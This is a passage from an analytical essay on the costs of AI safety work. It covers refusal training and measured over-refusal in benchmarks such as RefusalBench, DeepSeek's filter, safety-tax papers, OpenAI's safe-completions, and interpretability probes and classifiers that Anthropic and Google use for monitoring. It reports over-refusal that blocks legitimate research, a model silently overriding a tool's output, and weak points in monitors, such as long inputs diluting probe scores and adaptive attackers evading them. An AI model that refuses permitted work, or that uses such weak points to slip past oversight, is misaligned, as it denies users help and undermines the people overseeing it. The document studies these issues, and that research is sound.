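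This evidence comes mainly from universities and from companies that publish their training methods. Cui and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that leading models relied mainly on outcome rewards, and Wang and colleagues described the same approach as mainstream a year later. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their best reasoning models. Any of them could be using step-level rewards, or even human step labels, without outsiders knowing.

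## Refusal training and what it costs users

Process supervision is expensive for developers, who have to pay people to label reasoning steps. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful, takes much less work. Its main drawback is for users, because the model also declines some harmless requests. A user who gets no answer can try a rival's model instead.

DALL·E 2's restrictions may have driven users to less restricted rivals, which were more widely used, but Leike cautions in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that this is only a correlation. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, which would have attracted users whatever its limits. Customers also preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to base models, but Leike points out that this comparison ignores content restrictions. Refusals of legitimate requests could therefore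 add a performance tax that the comparison did not measure.

### Why a yes-or-no rule fails in both directions

In the simplest kind of refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each one with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The developer can then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer. OpenAI also trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to consult the company's content policy in their reasoning before replying, but they could still only answer in full or decline.

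*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice can depend on wording. The OpenAI researchers gave o3 two requests for the same information about the electrical equipment needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full, with figures. The second was slightly blunter, and o3 refused.

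A bomb-maker could therefore get the answer by choosing the first wording, while a fireworks technician who chose the second would get nothing. The rule failed in both cases because it depended on what the wording suggested about the user's intentions, which the model had no way to check. Changing which questions the model refuses does not help much. Students and researchers lose a useful tool if a developer tells the model never to answer questions about virology, but some of the full answers may be dangerous if the developer allows them.

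Models also learn to react to words that often appear in harmful requests, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Explaining a legitimate purpose can even make a refusal more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models of the kind a court could run on its own computers, and found that claims of legal authority could increase refusals of harmless requests. Other researchers had found the same effect when users told a model they were authorized to do cybersecurity work. Perhaps people with bad intentions claim authority so often in the training examples that models have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

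### Over-refusal in 2026

The best models now rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models thousands of prompts from existing safety tests in August 2026. The older over-refusal tests had become so easy that they barely distinguished the models.

Over-refusal is still common in specialized work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests to help with protein design. Researchers in this field now use language models to run long chains of software tools, and a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. The benchmark has 47 sets of three prompts, and each set repeats the same task with three different target proteins. The first is an ordinary human protein, the second comes from a dangerous microbe, and the third is a toxin or a protein from an organism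 under the strictest controls.

Given these same prompts, the models refused anywhere from less than 1% to about 95% of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest rate. A third of the prompts involved the riskiest proteins, a third intermediate ones, and a third harmless ones, so Kimi must have refused more than 80% of the harmless third.

A low refusal rate is not necessarily better. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any well-trained model should refuse, and tried each one five times on each model. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models refused every time. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, which seldom refused anything, each refused once in 75 attempts.

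Weidener and colleagues measure whether a model refuses the right things by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on the riskiest ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky requests.

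This score also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a high-risk prompt as correct. Those prompts describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. Some of the refusals that raise a model's score are therefore probably over-refusals.

Refusal training may not explain Anthropic's results at all. Nearly all of its models' refusals gave the same reason in much the same form, so Weidener and colleagues attributed them to something in Anthropic's service rather than the models themselves. The most likely cause is a separate safety classifier of the kind Anthropic runs to guard against biological weapons, though a refusal stops a researcher's work whichever part of the system it comes from.

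Companies now advertise lower rates of false refusals when they release new models, so they evidently believe customers care. False refusals remain a problem mostly in fields like biology, where they affect fewer customers and a wrong answer could do much more harm.

### What DeepSeek's filter blocked

DeepSeek published unusually clear figures on this trade-off in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company's online service adds a filter to the model. The filter first compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and 11 safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation.

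DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o sorted the answers into three groups: unsafe answers, refusals, and safe answers that dealt with the question. DeepSeek reported the first two as percentages, and the third is whatever remains:

| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Safe and relevant |
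|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% |

The filter cut unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points and added 21.7 points of refusals. The difference, 5 points, is the net loss of good answers. Whether that is a fair price depends on how much a refusal is worth. Suppose a safe, relevant answer is worth 1, an unsafe answer 0 and a refusal r. The filter improves the total if:

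64.2 + 27.3r > 69.2 + 5.6r

r > 5 / 21.7 ≈ 0.23

In a related test in 50 languages, DeepSeek gave a refusal four-fifths as many points as a safe answer, which makes the filter look clearly worthwhile. A customer who gets nothing from a refusal would set r, the value of a refusal, at 0 and prefer the service without the filter. The test questions were all on sensitive subjects, though, and most customers' questions would never match the keyword list.

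Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a model can give few unsafe answers without refusing often. It was almost as safe as o1 on this test but refused about a fourteenth as often. It answered the question and mentioned the risks more often than the others did. At least some of the refusals by o1 and by R1's filter were therefore unnecessary, even though the questions were chosen because they were dangerous.

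### Accuracy lost to safety training

Refusal training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to refusing. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model based on Qwen-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses.

The researchers trained the model separately on two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, has the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal. SafeChain, from earlier research, contains long reasoning about each request. They then measured how often the model gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions, and its average accuracy on three difficult math and science tests.

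| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more accurate but also much more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left almost a third of the answers harmful.

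Training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight GPUs. A developer who looked only at this near-zero development tax would miss the very large performance tax.

Two other reasoning models built on Qwen-32B-Instruct also lost about 15 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after DirectRefusal training. SafeChain had less consistent effects. One of these models lost a single point of accuracy, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

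A careful developer probably wouldn't accept losses this large, or need to. The researchers trained only on harmful questions, without mixing in mathematics or science to preserve the model's other skills. OpenAI had recovered most of InstructGPT's losses by mixing in pretraining data. The measure of harm is also broad. It includes a question asking for a Spanish swear word, which the model could answer with little risk of harm.

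### Attempts to shrink the loss

One explanation for the loss is that the safety examples are written in an unfamiliar style. People or other models usually write them, so the model being trained has to change how it reasons to imitate them, which may disturb its reasoning on other tasks. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea by having the model rewrite the examples in its own words before being trained on them. They kept the original whenever the rewritten version was too long or included comments on the rewriting instructions.

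They used a smaller relative of Huang's model, with 7 billion parameters. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7%. The rewriting prevented about three-quarters of the loss. The average safety score was slightly lower with the rewritten examples, at 96.3% compared with 99.5% for the originals, but both were far above the 38.3% the model started with.

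With two other safety datasets, the models trained on rewritten examples still lost about 14 and 16 points of accuracy. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as 10 examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. This suggests that the model could already recognize harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse them. If so, much of the accuracy loss in these experiments may come from training for longer than necessary.

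Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, go further and say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. They train on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, the computer works out which changes to the model's parameters would make it safer and which would make it better at reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

corrected safety change = s − [min(0, s · r) / |r|²] × r

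Here s is the safety change, r is the reasoning change, and s · r is negative when they pull in opposite directions. In a model with only two parameters, suppose that r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2). Then s · r is −1, and the corrected change is:

(−1, 2) + 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 2)

The safety change keeps everything except the part that would have undone the reasoning change. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for infinitely small steps and actual training steps are larger. It also protects only the skills that the reasoning problems exercise.

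The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score on standard tests from 44.0% to 92.8%. The model's average on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while a 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly on those tests.

But after safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model also wrongly refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts in three over-refusal tests, up from 4.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate, and lowered the safety scores by about 3 points. The safety scores that the researchers highlight match those of the version trained without these examples, which had the 47.7% refusal rate.

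The method replaced much of the tax on accuracy with over-refusal. Math and coding tests contain few questions that look dangerous, so a model can keep its full score on them while becoming much less useful to a nurse or a security engineer. Showing that a method has eliminated the tax requires testing for over-refusal as well as ability.

### Rewarding the safest useful answer

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing by introducing safe-completions, a kind of safety training that evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request.

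The first stage teaches the model three ways to respond. It can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. One scores its helpfulness and the other its compliance with OpenAI's content policy. The final reward is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

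Suppose the model writes three answers to a question that it could only answer fully by giving dangerous instructions:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and unsafe | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The safe overview scores much higher. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's announcement of the method, notes that a model can be safe by refusing everything. Under this reward, such a model would score badly unless its refusals included something useful, such as a clear explanation or a good alternative, which the helpfulness score credits.

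However, multiplying the scores does not make safety an absolute limit, because the safety score can fall between 0 and 1 for minor violations. If the detailed answer were a minor violation and scored 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is higher than the safe overview's. In this example, training would favour the detailed answer whenever its safety score was above 0.67. A developer who wants a firmer limit has to make the safety score drop steeply even for minor violations.

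With this training, GPT-5 handled the fireworks question differently from o3. It declined to give figures, referred the user to fire regulations and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draw up a checklist or a circuit template without numbers.

### How OpenAI tested safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair were similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and were meant to differ only in that one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The production pair were o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways. The researchers gave the models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed, and collected four answers to each. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illegal activity.

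A reasoning model labeled each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use based on its apparent intent, with dual-use meaning the information could serve either purpose. It also graded each answer as safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably less serious. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and more helpful in every category.

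When the new models gave an unsafe answer, it tended to be less dangerous. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

The helpfulness scores make the improvement look bigger than it was, because the researchers averaged them only over safe answers. Suppose a refusal-trained model gets ten dual-use questions. It answers eight in full, unsafely, and refuses two. The eight unsafe answers don't count, so its average helpfulness is 1, the score for a bare refusal. A second model gives ten safe overviews, each worth 3, and averages 3. But if the unsafe answers had counted, at 4 points each, the first model would have averaged:

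(8 × 4 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 3.4

Its users would have received more help on average, even though its reported score was much lower. The fireworks question is a real example of this. A professional would have found o3's answer more useful than GPT-5's, but o3's would not have counted toward the score.

The model could have made its large gain on malicious prompts just by declining more constructively. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition, a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, and one with a suitable alternative can score 3, so better refusals alone could add a point or two. They may be worth having, since some of those users have been misjudged, but they are a different kind of benefit from answering more questions.

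Human reviewers provided a better check. Three to five of them compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer. They judged helpfulness separately from safety. In the controlled pair, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30% of the time, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The results for GPT-5 Thinking and o3 were similar. The gain in helpfulness therefore seems real, at least for prompts about illegal activity.

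### Whether the trade-off disappeared

OpenAI changed its rules on illegal activity along with its training method. The old policy required the model to refuse any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, and any request that closely resembled one. The new policy forbids only answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a user who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods.

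The experiments do not separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new reward. A more permissive policy would make a model more helpful under any training method, and more answers would count as safe because the automatic grader judged safety by the policy. The human reviewers' ratings are again the best evidence, because the reviewers never saw the policy and still found the new answers at least as safe. But they were not necessarily experts and might not recognize a dangerous detail in an answer about chemistry.

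My reading of this evidence would be too generous if it ignored the users who lost something.

Safe-completions reduced the problem of over-refusal for people whose questions o3 refused outright, who now get an overview from GPT-5. They also created a smaller problem for people like the fireworks technician, who could once get exact figures from o3 but gets a list of regulations from GPT-5.

Some of the trade-off will remain under any method that uses only the text of a request. If a professional and a bomb-maker type the same words, the model has to give both of them the figures or neither. OpenAI also kept a request-based rule that the model should decline if the user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

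The benefits were also uneven across types of harmful content. OpenAI used safe-completions in every GPT-5 model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster model, gpt-5-main, was significantly better than GPT-4o at avoiding unsafe answers about illegal activity, which the company credits to the new training. It was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content violations to be minor. Giving an overview is a useful compromise when a technical question has two possible uses, but it helps less when someone asks for a threat.

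### Why developers still train models to refuse

Refusal training usually lowers a model's performance, and the large developers have kept it anyway, so improved performance cannot be their main reason for keeping it. Commercial pressure seems to have influenced the form it takes. OpenAI replaced bare refusals with answers that its reviewers preferred, and the leading models now rarely refuse ordinary, harmless requests.

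DeepSeek's choices suggest that responsibility for the answers also matters. It runs its filter on its own service, where one of the 11 standards requires compliance with local laws and policies. But the version of R1 that anyone can download comes without the filter. DeepSeek advises other companies to add a similar one, but they can decide whether to accept the extra refusals.

The filter makes the most difference against jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks to its test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter. With the filter, it gave unsafe answers 4.3% of the time and refused 87.3% of the time.

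## Reading a model's internals to find faults and monitor use

DeepSeek's keyword list is a crude way to choose which messages to check, but running a second large model on every message would be expensive. The model that answers the user already produces better information at no extra cost, in the long lists of numbers it computes for each answer and normally discards. Developers have tried using these numbers to trace faults to their causes and to monitor conversations for dangerous requests, both of which could be commercially valuable.

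### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer uses them to compute new ones. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, each with 768 activations per token. These activations hold information about the text so far, but a person can't tell what it is by looking at the raw numbers.

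A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. To build one, a developer runs labelled examples of dangerous and harmless requests through the model and records the activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(dangerous) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, with x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82%. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the model.

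A probe finds only what the developer has thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It breaks a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. For each token, one widely used version for GPT-2 small converts 768 activations into 24,576 features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from the few that are not. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes the use of many features at once. People, or another language model, then read the passages that make a feature most active and give it a label such as "cryptographic keys". To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers can add it to the model's activations or subtract it, which is called steering, and see whether the answers change.

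### How OpenAI traced bad answers to features

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, used features to look for the causes of bad behaviour. The researchers began with a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had also started to behave badly on other subjects. On some prompts it gave a misaligned answer on one attempt and a good one on another, and they collected 35 such pairs.

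Next they estimated how much each feature had contributed to the bad answer. The direct way is to set one feature to its average value and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. But OpenAI's sparse autoencoders typically have about two million features, and each would need its own run of the model. The researchers used an approximation instead:

contribution ≈ −slope × (feature's value − its average value)

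The slope is how quickly the answer's loss (minus the logarithm of its probability) rises as the feature gets stronger. Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average while the model processes the prompt. If the slope for the bad answer is −0.5, the feature's contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the bad answer would be about e¹ ≈ 2.7 times less likely with the feature at its average. If the slope for the good answer is 0.1, the feature's contribution to that answer is −0.2. The difference, 1.2, measures how far the feature favours the bad answer over the good one. The approximation is inaccurate if the slope changes a lot between the feature's actual value and its average.

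The researchers averaged these differences over all the pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest averages. They tested each feature by steering, subtracting it from the misaligned model and adding it to a well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the 100 features changed the models' behaviour in the expected direction. OpenAI's earlier method, which picked the features whose activity differed most between the two models, found fewer such features.

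They then used 148 pairs of answers to study a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first for both faults. It is most active in heated political writing, and the researchers named it "provocative". Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%.

A company would like to know that two faults share a cause, especially when one resembles the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report fixing a product, and the first fault was already known to come from training on false health information. Their method is useful for finding features that influence a known fault, but a developer with a puzzling fault mostly wants to know where it came from.

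### The language fault in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has reported that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, saved during training, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. It did not know why, so researchers investigated with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into sentences.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model. One receives a token's activations at a single layer and writes a short explanation of them. The other receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, on the theory that if a model can recover the activations from an explanation, the explanation must contain much of the information in them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026)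 scores the rebuilding on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but this score does not directly reward explanations for being true.

In the five conversations the researchers examined, where the model had switched language, the eventual language appeared in the explanations well before the model switched to it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. In the Russian case, references to Russian appeared even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to be treating the user as a native Russian speaker on almost no evidence.

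This led the researchers to suspect faulty fine-tuning examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. They searched the training data and found matching examples. The documented finding ends there, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes these examples as the cause and lists the case among the ways NLAs have improved Claude's reliability. It does not mention whether Anthropic corrected the examples, retrained the model or checked that the fault had gone.

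Still, this is a good example of debugging that could have commercial value, because any customer would notice a reply in the wrong language. The NLA explanations helped by suggesting what to look for, but they were probably not essential. A simple program that compares the languages of each prompt and its reply would find the same bad examples, once somebody thought to run it.

NLA explanations were also useful for investigating another fault, in which Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a software tool's output when it was surprising. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own figure. The researchers confirmed this with a separate method based on sparse autoencoder features.

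The confirmation was necessary because NLA explanations often contain false statements, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Broad themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than details. NLAs also take a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens about each token they explain. At 300 tokens each, explaining a 1,000-token answer would take 300,000 tokens. Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, so for now they are better suited to studying a few conversations closely.

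### Where simpler methods do as well

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record against methods that need less compute. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether their features could detect harmful requests better than raw activations. They trained probes on some kinds of request and tested them on others. A linear probe on the raw activations scored about 0.999 on the new kinds, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of harmful from harmless requests scores 1. A probe that used a single feature did much worse, even on its own training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds but distinctly worse on new ones.

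The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely than thousands of raw numbers to pick up accidental patterns in the examples. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Features did help the researchers debug their data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, and it worked only because the harmless examples contained questions and the others didn't. Had the researchers not noticed this, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tried using features to find faults in data, and got similar results with simpler methods.

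A feature with a convincing label can also suggest a false explanation. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The model got 79.7% right. A feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was about 56 times more active on the failures than on the successes. It responded almost only to sentences about someone handing over "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255. The false explanation suggested by the label was that GPT-2 confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

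Removing the feature did not help as expected, and the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two. When the researchers generated new sets of sentences, the model still failed with "the keys", but this feature was the strongest sign of failure in only one of five runs. Features also predicted failure no better than raw activations did. The best 100 features scored 0.927, on the same scale as Google DeepMind's probes, and the 768 raw activations scored 0.929. One task on one tiny model cannot establish how useful features are in Claude or GPT-5, but it does show why OpenAI's steering test matters.

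Reliably detecting a fault may not make it possible to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering failed to correct invented facts in all seven models tested. In all but the smallest models, output confidence detected invented facts at least as well as a probe of the model's internals.

The best commercial result for sparse autoencoders comes from Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to remove names, addresses and other personal data from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes on the features of a small model that runs alongside the main one. To protect privacy, Goodfire had to train the probes on invented messages. These probes worked better on real messages than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten adopted them. They cost 10 to 500 times less than using a large language model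 with about the same accuracy.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its account of its own success deserves some caution, but it also reports that a smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, matched the feature probes on one measure and beat them on another. Goodfire's case for probes is that a company already running them can add new ones at almost no extra cost and without affecting the existing ones.

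### Screening every conversation for about 1% more compute

Probes on raw activations have been adopted more widely, for monitoring. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

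Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks limited how far Anthropic could deploy the system. The old design checked questions and answers separately. Their first improvement was to check each part of an answer together with the question, which made the system harder to evade but took 50% more compute.

They recovered the cost by screening in two stages. A cheap first stage checks everything and passes suspicious conversations to an expensive second stage. If checking every conversation with the expensive classifier costs 1 unit, the combined cost is:

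cost = cost of the first stage + share passed on × 1

At first, both stages were language models. The first cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations:

0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so it was the obvious place to save money. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5%:

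0 + 0.055 = 0.055

This takes about an eighth of the computation needed before. The probe adds little because it uses activations that Claude has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

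The system can tolerate false alarms from the probe because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. Of a million conversations, about 55,000 go to the second stage and only 500 end in a refusal. The final decision combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the second classifier's score, weighted 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two language-model classifiers do.

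Anthropic paid people to look for weaknesses in each version:

| Design | Compute (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

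The saving in compute is large and well supported, but the other improvements are less certain. At the rate for the two language models, testers would have found an average of 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the probe made the system safer. The change evidently did not make the system much worse, though.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of scoring real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a trial alongside the live service. Anthropic's announcement compares it with the original 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the old design, it refused only 0.073%, and adding the probe raised refusals slightly from 0.036%. Most of the drop must have come from something other than the probe, perhaps better training or a different threshold for blocking.

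An average over all conversations also doesn't show which users are refused. If 1% of conversations concern biology or chemistry and all the refusals occur in them, the refusal rate for those conversations is 5%, which would matter a great deal to the protein designers who already suffer from over-refusal. Anthropic calculated the figure of 1% extra compute for Claude Opus 4, and the same checks would add a larger percentage to a model that takes less compute to run.

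### Google's probes in Gemini

Google has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to screen because attackers and defenders often ask similar questions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking every request with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of the service. Their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

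The probe Google chose for further experiments had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly to judge the requests, had an error of 2.04%, and the smaller Flash-Lite had 3.71%. Google counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and false alarms could affect many customers.

Suppose that 100 requests in a million are attacks. The chosen probe missed about 8.6% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests:

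attacks caught = 100 × 0.914 ≈ 91

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000

There would be about 77 false alarms for every attack caught. A company that blocked every flagged request would annoy thousands of programmers, so a second check is worth the expense. In Google's version, the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the uncertain ones. Passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

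Very long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks in them, because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands. The researchers' chosen probe scores the input in windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which cut the misses to 3%. But in the hardest test of deliberate evasion, it still missed 42% of attacks, and the researchers say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

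Probes also need upkeep. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on monitors that go stale when a developer updates the model, and warns that a high test score does not guarantee a useful alarm. Keeping probes accurate is therefore a recurring development tax, though probably a small one for a company that has already built the tools.

### What explains adoption

Companies have adopted methods for reading a model's internals more for cheap monitoring than for debugging. Anthropic and Google both run probes in products that millions of people use, while the published debugging cases are a handful of investigations by the companies' own researchers, with no measured savings of time or money.

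But low cost explains how these companies monitor better than why they do it. Anthropic was already running its weapons safeguards, as its own policy required, before it had the cheaper version. Screening for weapons does not make Claude better at the work its customers pay for, so a developer interested only in revenue would avoid even a 1% cost unless it feared lawsuits, regulation or scandal.

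Lower costs make it easier to monitor more. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic added probes for cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and acknowledged that they would interfere with some legitimate security work. This is consistent with cost having limited monitoring before, but worries about how the new model could help attackers explain the change at least as well.

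Among companies, linear probes have spread much further than the understanding of models that interpretability research originally promised. A probe is an ordinary classifier with an unusually good source of data, and a developer can use one without understanding how the model works. Google DeepMind's team describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how it gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer models and turned to practical problems. Anthropic's team has moved the same way. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

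Lindsey's reasons are mostly about safety. Claude and other systems have been involved in serious incidents that need explaining, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. There is also some commercial interest. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Such talks could be about safety, better products or both.

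### Concealed goals

The probes in Claude and Gemini are designed to detect dangerous requests and answers, not a model that is hiding its own aims. Training a probe to detect hidden aims would require labelled examples of a model pursuing them, and a developer would probably struggle to get reliable examples from a commercial model.

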